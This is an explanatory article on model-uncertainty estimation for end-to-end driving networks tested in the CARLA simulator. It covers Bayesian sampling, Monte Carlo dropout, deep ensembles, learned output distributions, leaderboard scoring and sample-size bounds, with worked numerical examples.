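# Model uncertainty estimation for autonomous driving in the CARLA simulator

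## What is model uncertainty, and what does CARLA let researchers test?

In autonomous driving, model uncertainty estimation estimates how well a driving network's training data support each of its outputs. A network that turns camera images into steering angles does not provide this measure on its own. It outputs an angle for every image, even when the road is unlike any in its training data. Researchers test estimation methods in CARLA, an open-source urban driving simulator in which a program drives a car among simulated traffic.

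In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained several driving programs on recordings from Town01, one of CARLA's towns, and then tested them in roundabouts. Town01 has only T junctions, according to CARLA's *3rd. Maps and navigation*, so the recordings included no roundabouts. Four existing programs, none of which took account of model uncertainty, completed between 0% and 20% of their 50 attempts without a driving fault. After the same training, two of them could solve nearly every route in Town02, a smaller town of the same kind. (The paper's text gives "almost 0%" for those two in roundabouts, but its table gives 8% and 20%.) In the roundabouts, as on straight streets, the car received a definite command at every moment, with no indication that the command was a guess.

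One of the four programs got the position of everything around it directly from the simulator instead of a camera and still failed all 50 attempts, so poor vision cannot be the whole explanation.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The programs lacked examples. Epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty, is uncertainty about the model itself that comes from limited training data. Many different networks fit the recordings from Town01 equally well and still disagree about what to do in a roundabout. Recordings of roundabouts should reduce this uncertainty, but more hours in Town01 should do little. Filos and colleagues call this uncertainty reducible, and when they added expert demonstrations from the hardest new scenes, the success rate in those scenes rose. The difference between the scenes in the training data and the scenes the car meets is called a distribution shift, and scenes outside the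 training range are called out-of-distribution.

Now suppose the network has trained on thousands of roundabouts. Another car is already in the ring, and it may leave at the next exit or carry on round. That is aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty in the situation itself. Say that half of all cars leave. After 10 observations the standard error of the estimated share is about 0.16, and after 1,000 it is about 0.016, so the epistemic part has almost gone. The next car is still a coin toss. (A camera sharp enough to show the car's indicator would help, but that is a new kind of input, not more of the same data.)

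In symbols, let $y$ be the quantity to predict, $x$ the current observation, $D$ the training data and $\theta$ the weights of a network, which range over all the values that $D$ leaves plausible. The total variance then splits in two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

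The first term is the spread that each plausible network predicts, averaged over the networks. The second is how much each network's mean prediction differs from the others', and it shrinks as data rule out more networks. Practical estimators approximate this disagreement, usually with a handful of networks or random variations of one, so researchers have to test whether the estimate rises in a roundabout and falls once roundabouts are added to the training data.

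How well a network handles new conditions depends on which data its training lacked. In *CARLA*, the paper that introduced the simulator, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) trained a network on about 14 hours of human driving in a single town under four kinds of weather. On longer routes through empty streets, it reached 86% of its goals in the training conditions, 84% in new weather and 40% in a new town. They attribute this difference to training data that varied in weather but not in town. The new weather, cloudy daytime and soft rain at sunset, was also fairly similar to the training weather, which included daytime rain and clear sunsets. Conditions labeled as new may therefore be only a slight distribution shift for the network.

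### What the simulator supplies

CARLA consists of a server, which computes the physics and draws the scene, and a client, which passes sensor readings to the driving program and sends its steering, throttle and brake commands back to the server. The 2017 version had two towns, with 2.9 km and 1.4 km of road, and 18 combinations of weather and light. CARLA's *Maps and navigation* now lists twelve towns, including Town03, which has a roundabout, and two secret towns that the developers reserve for the public CARLA leaderboard. Version 0.9.16 came out in September 2025. Leaderboard entrants can fit their car with cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar, which measures distances with a laser.

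The simulator also gives researchers the true state of the world, which they cannot get on a real street. The client can read the exact position and outline of every vehicle and pedestrian, the state of the traffic lights, and the force of every impact. Researchers therefore know when a crash happened and what the driving program should have perceived just before it.

Access to the simulator's true state also lets researchers program a driver for models to learn from. Filos and colleagues took their demonstrations from CARLA's autopilot, which follows hand-written rules. For *TransFuser*, Chitta, Prakash and colleagues (2022) wrote a similar rule-based expert, which projects the movements of all nearby road users up to four seconds ahead at intersections and stops the car if it predicts a collision. Such an expert can label hundreds of thousands of frames without a human driver, but it cannot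 itself enter the leaderboard, whose rules forbid access to the true state.

Researchers can also use CARLA to test situations that would be too dangerous to stage in the real world. Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave the example of a child running into the road. CARLA's *Traffic manager*, a tutorial on the component that drives the other cars, shows how to make chosen cars ignore red lights with a set probability, or how to send two streams of traffic along fixed paths until they jam. A fixed random seed can make the traffic repeat its behaviour. Version 0.9.11 added a deterministic mode (CARLA, 2020), which gives identical traffic from run to run as long as conditions stay the same. It works only in synchronous mode, where the simulator waits for the client before each step.

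In CARLA, researchers can stage the same hazard many times, with a different uncertainty estimator or a different response each time. Filos and colleagues collected 50 crash scenes for each program under study and recorded the uncertainty four seconds before impact, which nobody could do on public roads. But if the tested car brakes earlier than it did in a previous run, the cars around it react, and the two runs no longer match.

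### Training a driver, and two ways to test it

Most driving programs in this field are trained by imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions or trajectories. This requires no trial and error and no explicit definition of good driving, but the network can learn only what the recordings show. A careful expert seldom leaves the lane, so the recordings seldom show how to return to it.

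Reinforcement learning lets the program act and adjusts it towards actions that earn a higher reward. In 2017, Dosovitskiy and colleagues rewarded speed and progress and penalized collisions and straying onto the sidewalk or the opposite lane. After about 12 days of simulated driving, their program reached 7% of its goals in traffic in the training town, against 83% for imitation learning. Combinations of the two have since done better. In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) started with a network trained by imitation and continued with reinforcement learning in 64 parallel copies of CARLA. The share of successful drives on a set of long, difficult routes rose from zero to 25%.

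An open-loop test scores a network's outputs on recorded data, for example by the average distance between the positions it plans and the positions the expert's car later occupied. The outputs don't affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the outputs move the car and so change what it sees next. A small steering error puts the car nearer the kerb than the expert ever drove, the next image is then slightly out-of-distribution, and the next error tends to be larger. Imitation learning can therefore cause distribution shift even in a town that the training data cover well. Shi and colleagues identify this problem as the main weakness of imitation-trained planners, and those in their comparison failed every long route. An open-loop test can show whether an uncertainty estimate rises on strange images, but testing whether acting on the estimate prevents a crash requires a closed loop.

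### Scoring a drive

Success rate is the simplest closed-loop measure, but its definition varies. Dosovitskiy and colleagues counted a drive as successful if the car reached the goal in time, even if it hit something on the way. Filos and colleagues counted only drives with no recorded infractions, such as collisions or running a red light.

The driving score gives partial credit. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed, $R$, by an infraction penalty, $P$, which starts at 1 and falls with each fault, and then averages over routes. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* every collision with a vehicle multiplies $P$ by 0.60 and every red light by 0.70. A car that completes 90% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light therefore scores

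$$90 \times 0.60 \times 0.70 = 90 \times 0.42 = 37.8.$$

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* keeps these factors and adds further penalties, among them one for driving much more slowly than nearby traffic. The current version scores differently. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, in force since March 2025, each fault adds a coefficient to a sum, and the penalty is

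$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where $n_j$ counts the faults of type $j$ and $c_j$ is 0.70 for a vehicle collision and 0.40 for a red light. The same drive now scores $90 / 2.1 \approx 42.9$, with no change in the driving. CARLA's developers advise against comparing scores from 2.1 with scores from 2.0.

The developers changed the formula because entrants had found that they could score higher by stopping early. When penalties are multiplied, each new infraction reduces the whole score earned so far. A car that stops after a faultless 60% of its route keeps 60 points. If it drove to the end and hit three vehicles, it would get 21.6 under the old rule and 32.3 under the new one, leaving aside the penalties for slowness. The developers say that early stopping will no longer work, but in this example it still gives the higher score, though by a smaller margin. This matters for uncertainty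 methods because many of them brake when uncertainty is high. A better driving score from such a method can mean that the car avoided a crash, or only that it stopped before further infractions could lower its score. The share of the route completed helps to distinguish the two.

Three benchmarks recur in the literature. Longest6, from Chitta and colleagues, has 36 routes averaging 1.5 km, the six longest in each of six towns, with dense traffic and staged hazards. LAV is a set of test routes that shares its name with a driving method that learns to predict the trajectories of all nearby vehicles. Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 m, each built around one safety-critical scenario.

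A program's score depends heavily on the benchmark. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, SimLingo, a program trained by imitation, has a driving score of 85.1 on Bench2Drive but 13.1 on Longest6 v2, where longer routes allow more faults to accumulate. A hard benchmark doesn't necessarily contain a distribution shift. Chitta and colleagues trained on all eight public towns in their version of CARLA, including the six in the original Longest6, so their results reflect performance in dense traffic more than on unfamiliar roads.

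### Ranking and calibration

Ranking, one of two different tests of an uncertainty estimate, checks whether the estimate is higher before failures than at other times. To use the estimate as an alarm, researchers choose a threshold above which the alarm goes off. The true alarm rate is the share of failures that the alarm precedes, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless moments that set it off. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots the true alarm rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the estimate is higher before a randomly chosen failure than at a randomly chosen harmless moment. An area of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 means it is no better than guessing.

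Someone still has to choose the threshold, and Filos and colleagues set theirs on validation data to match a fixed rate of missed failures. False alarms deserve as much attention as missed failures, because failures are rare. At one reading per second, a ten-minute drive has 600 readings, so a 5% false alarm rate means about 30 false alarms, even if the drive contains no real danger.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches the observed frequency. If it outputs 90% intervals for another car's position, about 90% of those intervals should contain the car's true position. Similarly, about 10% of the drives assigned a 10% collision probability should end in a collision.

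An estimate can pass either test and fail the other. Imagine 100 drives, 10 of which end in a collision, and two estimators that each state a collision probability in advance:

| | Stated for the 10 drives that crash | Stated for the 90 safe drives | Area under the ROC curve | Collisions implied (actual: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator A | 2% | 1% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Estimator B | 10% | 10% | 0.5 | 10 |

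Estimator A assigns a higher crash probability to every drive that ends in a crash than to any drive that doesn't, so a threshold of 1.5% flags every crash with no false alarms. However, the probabilities it assigns are far too low. Estimator B is calibrated on these drives, but it is useless as an alarm because it assigns them all the same probability, so any threshold flags all of them or none.

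Which failure is worse depends on the use. An alarm or a handover to a fallback controller needs good ranking and a sensible threshold, while a planner that weighs the chance of a collision against the harm of a delay needs probabilities that are about right. Estimator A is easier to correct because, with enough held-out drives, a researcher can map its "2%" to a realistic figure without changing the ranking, whereas no rescaling can make estimator B separate the drives. But this correction depends on new drives resembling the held-out ones, which they don't under a distribution shift.

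## How can a driving network report its own uncertainty?

Estimating a driving network's epistemic uncertainty requires comparing predictions made with different weights, but training normally produces only one fixed set. Bayesian methods sample different weights for one network, while deep ensembles train several networks separately. Training a single network to output a probability distribution over actions takes less compute, but that distribution mainly describes aleatoric uncertainty.

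### Bayesian networks

In a Bayesian neural network, the weights $\theta$ have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. Researchers start with a prior, $p(\theta)$, which states which weights are plausible before any training, often a Gaussian centred on zero. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data $D$ to give the posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{\int p(D \mid \theta')\, p(\theta')\, d\theta'}$$

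Here $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the expert's recorded actions. Weights that fit the recordings become more probable. To choose an action $y$ for an image $x$, the driving program draws $T$ sets of weights from the posterior and averages their predictions:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, \theta_t)$$

How far the $T$ predictions differ is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

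The posterior is hard to compute because it contains an integral over every combination of weights. Trying ten values for each of only 100 weights would take $10^{100}$ evaluations, and driving networks have far more weights. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* that there is no exact formula either, because the network is nonlinear. They trained steering networks in CARLA with three approximations: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, mean-field variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout.

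Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior without computing the integral. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape that is low where the posterior probability is high. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a few small steps (ten in the CARLA experiments), and accepts or rejects its final position. Only differences in height matter, so the integral cancels out. After enough repetitions, the accepted positions follow the posterior, whatever its shape.

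This is the most faithful of the three methods, but it is slow because each step must compute the slope of the landscape from the training data. Michelmore and colleagues sampled only the last four layers and kept the image-processing layers fixed. Their samples therefore capture uncertainty about how to steer given the image features, but not about the features themselves.

Mean-field variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, $q(\theta)$, in which each weight has its own independent Gaussian. Training adjusts the means and variances to maximize

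$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

The first term rewards a good fit to the recordings. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the prior. Once $q$ is fitted, sampling from it is quick.

The weak point of this method is that $q$ treats the weights as independent. For example, two weights might have equal posterior variances and a correlation of −0.9 because the recordings fix their sum much more tightly than their difference. The best-fitting $q$ then gives each weight only $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of its true variance. On a familiar image, the output depends mostly on the sum, and $q$ overstates its variance (0.38 instead of 0.20, in units of one weight's true variance). On an unfamiliar image, the output may depend on the difference, whose true variance is 3.8. The estimate from $q$ is still 0.38,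 which is ten times too small in a case where a warning would be useful. Real networks have many more weights, and their error may be smaller or larger.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout started as a way to stop networks from memorizing their training data: each training step switches off a random selection of units. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same image through the network $T$ times, and uses the mean and variance of the outputs. Amini, Soleimany and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control*, give the formulas for steering:

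$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x, \theta_t), \qquad \operatorname{Var} \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x, \theta_t)^2 - \bar{y}^2$$

Here $f(x, \theta_t)$ is the steering output with the $t$-th random pattern of units switched off. Mathematically, this is also variational inference, with a distribution $q$ that keeps or deletes groups of weights at random. The method needs no change to a network that already trains with dropout.

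The spread depends on the dropout rate, however. Consider an output that adds up the contributions $w_i h_i$ of many units, each of which drops out with probability $p$, with the usual rescaling by $1/(1-p)$. Its variance is

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \sum_i (w_i h_i)^2.$$

The factor in front is 0.11 when $p = 0.1$ and 1 when $p = 0.5$, so the same weights give nine times the variance at the higher dropout rate. In practice the ratio would differ, because retraining at the new rate would also change the weights. Amini and colleagues blended a human's steering with the network's in proportion to the variance, so the scale factor in their formula has to depend on the dropout rate. Michelmore and colleagues learned the rates during training and got 0.1, 0.08 and 0.08 in the last three layers. This avoids having to guess the rates, but a variance threshold tuned for one network still doesn't carry over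 to another.

The formula also makes it harder to tell whether dropout variance tracks missing data. In 2018, Amini and colleagues trained a network on more than seven hours of real driving in a Toyota Prius and found higher variance on tight turns, which were also rarer in their data. An epistemic estimate should rise where data is scarce, but part of this rise may come from the size of the steering angle. If all the contributions $w_i h_i$ double, the angle doubles and the variance quadruples, even though the network has seen the same amount of data.

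The uncertainty estimate also depends on which units drop out. Neighbouring units in an image-processing layer carry nearly the same information, so switching off one changes little. Amini and colleagues also tried switching off a whole feature map, the grid of responses from one image filter. The average error divided by the estimated variance fell from 2.67 to 1.74, so large errors with a small estimated variance became less of a problem.

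### Deep ensembles

To build a deep ensemble, researchers train $M$ networks on the same recordings, each from different random starting weights and with the data in a different order. The method doesn't use a prior or a posterior. Training pushes all the networks towards the expert's action in scenes similar to those in the recordings. It doesn't make them agree in other scenes, so their different starting points can lead to different outputs.

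Huang, Wu and Lv (2021), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving*, built an ensemble of this kind to guide a reinforcement learning agent. They preferred it to Monte Carlo dropout as simpler and computationally cheaper. Each member $i$ outputs a mean action $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the ensemble combines them:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \mu_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \sigma_i^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (\mu_i - \mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

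This is the general variance split applied to $M$ trained networks: the mean of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted means.

Suppose five members predict steering on CARLA's scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and each gives a variance of 0.001 in both of two scenes:

| Scene | Predicted means | Average | Mean of variances | Variance of means | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
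| Familiar | 0.10, 0.12, 0.08, 0.11, 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0012 |
| Unfamiliar | −0.40, 0.35, 0.10, −0.20, 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.096 | 0.097 |

For the unfamiliar scene, the variance of the means is

$$\frac{0.45^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.35^2}{5} = \frac{0.48}{5} = 0.096.$$

Epistemic uncertainty makes up 17% of the total in the familiar scene and 99% in the unfamiliar one. The variance predicted by any single ensemble member is the same in both scenes, so it could not have been used to detect the unfamiliar one.

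The average of 0.05 in the unfamiliar scene is also a bad action, and no member proposed it. Two members steer left and three steer right, two of them sharply, while the average sends the car almost straight ahead. Michelmore and colleagues describe the same danger with an obstacle in the middle of the road. If passing on the left or right is equally likely, a controller that minimizes squared error takes the mean and drives into the obstacle. Their own controllers used the most likely steering angle instead, which avoids the dangerous average but can still choose the wrong side.

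Five members also give only a rough estimate of the variance. For normally distributed outputs, the standard error of a variance computed from five values is about 70% of the variance itself. The 480-fold difference in the table is far beyond that, but a doubling from one moment to the next could easily be noise.

A more serious problem is that ensemble members trained on the same data can share an error, which a measure of their disagreement doesn't detect. If all five steer 0.30 on a straight road, the variance of their means is zero. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, found a shared error in three CARLA driving programs with quite different architectures: TransFuser, TCP and LAV. All three receive target points, which are positions along the route about 30 m apart on average. The expert's recorded path always runs through these points, so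 the programs learned to head for the nearest one when the scene was unfamiliar. This brought the car back to its lane when a target point was near, but when the next point lay beyond a turn, TransFuser and TCP cut the corner and drove into the opposing lane.

This evidence is indirect, because Jaeger and colleagues did not combine the three programs into an ensemble. But networks that share an architecture and training recordings have even more in common than these programs did, and different random starting weights would not remove a pattern that runs through all the training data.

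### Entropy, mutual information and agreement

Variance suits a single number such as a steering angle. Many networks instead output a probability for each of several options. Michelmore and colleagues, for example, divided steering into intervals of 0.1. The usual measure of spread is then the entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of option $k$. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. With several sampled networks, it splits in much the same way as the variance:

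$$\underbrace{H\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t\Big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $p_t$ is the distribution from the $t$-th network, and $I$ is the mutual information between the action and the weights: how much learning the correct weights would reduce uncertainty about the action. Two cases with only two options show why the split matters (natural logarithms):

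| Output of the sampled networks | Total entropy | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 50% left, 50% right | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Half give 100% left, half give 100% right | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

In the top row, the networks all predict that experts go either way, and more recordings won't change that. In the bottom row, they have learned contradictory rules. Total entropy is the same in both rows, so it doesn't distinguish an ambiguous scene from an unfamiliar one.

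Entropy also does not account for the distance between options. An even split between steering 0.1 and 0.2 has the same entropy as an even split between −0.9 and 0.9, although the choice between 0.1 and 0.2 hardly matters on the road. Variance separates the two cases (0.0025 against 0.81), but it cannot distinguish one broad peak from two narrow ones.

Michelmore and colleagues therefore added real-time decision confidence, which is the share of sampled networks whose output lies within a chosen distance of the action the car is about to take. With a distance of 0.1, the averages in the steering example give a confidence of 100% in the familiar scene and 20% in the unfamiliar one. The measure tests the chosen action directly, but it doesn't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty when each network's output is itself random.

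This share needs many samples. To estimate it within a margin $a$, with a probability of at most $\delta$ of missing that margin, their bound requires

$$n > \frac{1}{2a^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound requires 185 samples per decision for a margin of 0.1 and 738 for a margin of 0.05. It covers the worst case, and Michelmore and colleagues note that sequential sampling can need fewer.

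### One network that outputs a distribution

A network can also learn to output a variance next to its prediction, although the recordings contain no labels for uncertainty. The trick lies in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{(y - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

Suppose the network's steering is typically off by 0.2 in a certain kind of scene. The loss is lowest when the predicted variance is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. A smaller variance, such as 0.01, raises the loss by increasing the first term, and a larger one, such as 0.16, raises it by increasing the second. Over many recordings, the network learns to output a high variance where the expert's behaviour is hard to predict.

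*VTGNet* (Cai, Sun and colleagues, 2020) applies this loss to a whole trajectory. It uses the last 1.5 seconds of camera images and motion to predict the car's position and speed at 22 moments over the next three seconds, with a separate variance for each value. The network can therefore assign low variance to the next few metres and high variance to what follows. Predicting the variances also made the trajectories more accurate than those of an otherwise identical network without variance prediction.

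In a difficult CARLA test, Cai and colleagues disturbed the steering every five seconds. In some tests they also replaced the car with a motorcycle, which the network had never driven, and some of the motorcycle tests took place in a new town. Their success rates imply that 168 of 360 drives failed. The network had output a high uncertainty in 80% of the failures, but about 34 failures came without a warning, including one in which it drove straight into the vehicle ahead. Cai and colleagues say that a human could have prevented the failures that came with a warning by stepping in, but they did not test this. They also don't give the threshold for "high" or the number of false alarms, so the 80% alone doesn't show how well the estimate separates dangerous moments from harmless ones.

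A single Gaussian has one peak, so it cannot represent "left or right, but not straight on". A Gaussian mixture can:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(y;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

The weights $\pi_k$ add up to one. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic End-to-End Vehicle Navigation in Complex Dynamic Environments with Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, used such a mixture for a car's speed and heading over the next three seconds. The formula for its total variance has the same form as an ensemble's. But an ensemble's means come from separate training runs, while a mixture's peaks come from one network and describe the variety in the recorded driving, so the distance between the peaks is aleatoric uncertainty.

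Their network, PMP-net, produces two control actions: $a_1$ directly from the sensor features, and $a_2$ from a controller that follows the planned motion. The car executes a blend of the two,

$$a = (1 - \lambda)\, a_1 + \lambda\, a_2, \qquad \lambda = e^{-c_1 \max(0,\; \sum \sigma^2 - c_2)},$$

where $\sum \sigma^2$ is the plan's accumulated variance and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Up to a variance of $c_2$ the car follows the plan alone, and beyond that the direct action gradually takes over. However, $a_1$ comes without any variance of its own and relies on the same sensor features, so it may be no better in a scene that makes the plan unreliable.

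In 2020, PMP-net completed 72% to 100% of its drives without a collision in twelve combinations of town, weather and traffic, and beat all three comparison programs in each. Those programs used only a camera, while PMP-net also had lidar and radar. Cai and colleagues did not test PMP-net without the blend, so the results don't show what the variance contributed.

*VADv2* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces Gaussians with a fixed set of 4,096 trajectories, each three seconds long. The set starts with a random recorded trajectory and grows by repeatedly adding the one whose endpoint is furthest from those already chosen. For each scene, the network gives every trajectory a score between 0 and 1. Training raises the score of the trajectory closest to the expert's and lowers the scores of those that would hit someone or leave the road. Each recording shows only one choice, but if half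 the drivers in similar scenes overtake and half stay behind, the loss pushes the scores towards those shares. The car then follows the top-scoring trajectory, so it carries out one complete manoeuvre rather than an average of two.

To measure the benefit of modelling several options, Jiang and colleagues replaced the menu of trajectories with a head that predicts one trajectory directly. On NAVSIM, a benchmark based on real driving data, the menu version scored 90.6 against 89.4 in light traffic and 87.7 against 85.8 in dense traffic. The menu therefore helped a little, and somewhat more in dense traffic, where other road users leave more options open. They also suggest using the top trajectory's probability to decide when a rule-based planner should take over.

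That switch would need care because the top probability depends on how finely the menu divides similar trajectories. If a finer menu splits a trajectory with a probability of 80% into ten near-copies, each may get 8%, although the plan is no less certain. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) describes a much denser menu that combines every path in one set with every speed profile in another, so 100 of each would make 10,000 trajectories. The total probability of all trajectories close to the chosen one would be more stable than the top probability alone.

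TransFuser++, which Jaeger and colleagues introduced in 2023, limits the distribution to speed. Its expert drove at one of four target speeds: 29, 18, 7 or 0 km/h. The network gives each a raw score $z_k$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The car drives at the probability-weighted average of the possible speeds. If the network gives 29 km/h a probability of 60% and 0 km/h a probability of 40%, the car aims for 17.4 km/h, a speed the expert never chose. Averaging steering choices can point the car at an obstacle, but averaging speeds slows it down while the situation is unclear. In towns withheld from training, using the average gave a driving score of 50 and 0.83 vehicle collisions per kilometre, compared with 40 and 1.25 when the car took the most likely speed. The older version of the network, which predicted future positions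 and had no explicit probabilities, scored 49. Jaeger and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to blend fast and slow futures into a medium speed, so it already slowed down in unclear situations.

None of these outputs is dependable on unfamiliar inputs. Training fits the predicted variance or probability only to scenes in the training data, and on other scenes the network extrapolates it, as it does the steering. Huang and colleagues say they use an ensemble because a single network's mean and variance are both unreliable outside the training data. A softmax's probabilities must also add up to one even if no option fits. Raw scores of 2 and 1 give the first option 73%. If an odd image makes all the network's responses five times stronger, the scores become 10 and 5, and the same option gets 99%. VTGNet's 80% shows that a learned variance often rises when something goes wrong, but training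 doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Cost per decision

| Method | Training | Network runs per decision | Uncertainty captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | One long sampling run that stores many sets of weights | One per stored set | Epistemic |
| Mean-field variational inference | One network with a mean and a variance for each weight | One per sample | Epistemic |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One ordinary network with dropout | One per sample | Epistemic |
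| Deep ensemble | Every member from scratch | One per member | Epistemic |
| Output distribution | One network with extra outputs | One | Aleatoric |

Sampled networks and ensemble members also capture aleatoric uncertainty if each one outputs a distribution of its own, as in the steering example.

PMP-net took about 75 hours to train on two graphics cards, so an ensemble of five would take about 375 hours on the same hardware. The delay while driving matters more. TransFuser++ took 50 milliseconds per frame on a 2023 test machine. Running five such networks one after another would take 250 milliseconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 2.8 m. Running them in parallel avoids most of the delay but requires more hardware.

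The amount of computation each method requires may help explain which ones CARLA planners use. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) reviews five approaches to uncertainty in planners that drive in CARLA, including PMP-net, VTGNet, VADv2 and TransFuser++. As the paper describes them, none of these approaches involves sampling network weights or training an ensemble.

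Sharing most of the computation between samples saves time, but the samples also share any errors made in that part. Michelmore and colleagues resampled only the last layers, so the image processing had to run only once per frame. Wintel and colleagues draw 128 candidate trajectories from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into plans, and still process 29 frames per second, against 33 for TransFuser++ on the same graphics card. But all 128 candidates start from the same processed image, so if the image-processing layers miss a pedestrian, the candidates can all follow the same path through that pedestrian.

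## Does a Bayesian controller's uncertainty warn of a collision?

Sampling only a network's last layers makes it possible to compute the network's uncertainty quickly enough to use while driving. In 2019, Michelmore and colleagues used this to stop a car in CARLA before it hit a parked vehicle. In conditions unlike those in its training, the steering network alone had an estimated safety of 0.00. Adding rules that slowed or stopped the car when the network's uncertainty was high raised the estimate to 0.90. This result covers one obstacle and one of the study's three inference methods. The peer-reviewed study appeared at ICRA 2020, a robotics conference.

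### The controllers

All three controllers are versions of PilotNet, a network that NVIDIA designed to turn camera images into steering angles. Each receives one image from a camera at the front of the car, reduced to 64 × 48 grayscale pixels. They choose a steering interval but don't control speed, so any braking has to come from a separate rule.

The recordings cover three scenarios: a right turn at a roundabout, a straight road, and a straight road with a stationary vehicle on it. Either a person or CARLA's autopilot drove. The weather was always "clear noon", so rain or evening light is a distribution shift for these networks.

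### Safety of a drive, confidence in a decision

Michelmore and colleagues define probabilistic safety as the chance that the car stays within a set of safe states for a whole drive. If $s_k$ is the state of the simulated world at step $k$, $S$ the safe set and $T$ the last step, then

$$P(\text{safe}) = P(s_k \in S \ \text{ for every } k = 0, 1, \dots, T).$$

A single unsafe step makes the whole drive unsafe. If each of 300 steps had an independent 0.1% chance of leaving the safe set, the probability of a safe drive would be only $0.999^{300} \approx 0.74$. Safety doesn't depend on progress, so a car that never moves can have a safety of 1.

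Real-time decision confidence is the share of sampled networks that steer close to the chosen action. It measures confidence in a single decision instead of a whole drive. If half the sampled networks steer −0.4 to pass an obstacle and half steer 0.4, their average is 0, a dangerous choice with a confidence of 0%. Steering 0.4 has a confidence of 50%, which is still low enough to justify a warning.

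The warning depends on the networks disagreeing. If every network gives "left" 51% and "right" 49%, they all choose left. Counting only their top choices then gives a confidence of 100%, even though each network is almost evenly split.

A Bayesian controller can be uncertain without crashing, or confident at every step and still hit a parked car, so Michelmore and colleagues had to test the uncertainty warnings in a closed loop.

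### How many runs are enough?

The sample-size bound for decision confidence also applies to probabilistic safety, because each simulated drive is either safe or unsafe, just as each sampled network either agrees with the chosen action or doesn't. It follows from a Chernoff-type bound on the chance that the share $\hat\eta$ observed in $n$ independent trials is more than a margin $a$ away from the true probability $\eta$:

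$$P(|\hat\eta - \eta| > a) \le 2e^{-2na^2}.$$

To keep that chance at or below $\delta$, set the right-hand side to at most $\delta$ and take logarithms:

$$2e^{-2na^2} \le \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 2na^2 \ge \ln\frac{2}{\delta} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{1}{2a^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Michelmore and colleagues write $\theta$ for the margin and $\gamma$ for the chance of missing it, and use a strict inequality. With both at 0.05, 738 simulated drives are needed in place of the 738 samples per decision. Reducing the margin to 0.01, a fifth of its size, takes 25 times as many drives, or 18,445. At 30 seconds each, that is about 154 hours of simulated driving instead of six.

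The bound holds for any true probability, so it requires more runs than necessary when failures are rare. A margin of 0.001 would require more than 1.8 million runs, but about 3,000 runs without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.001.

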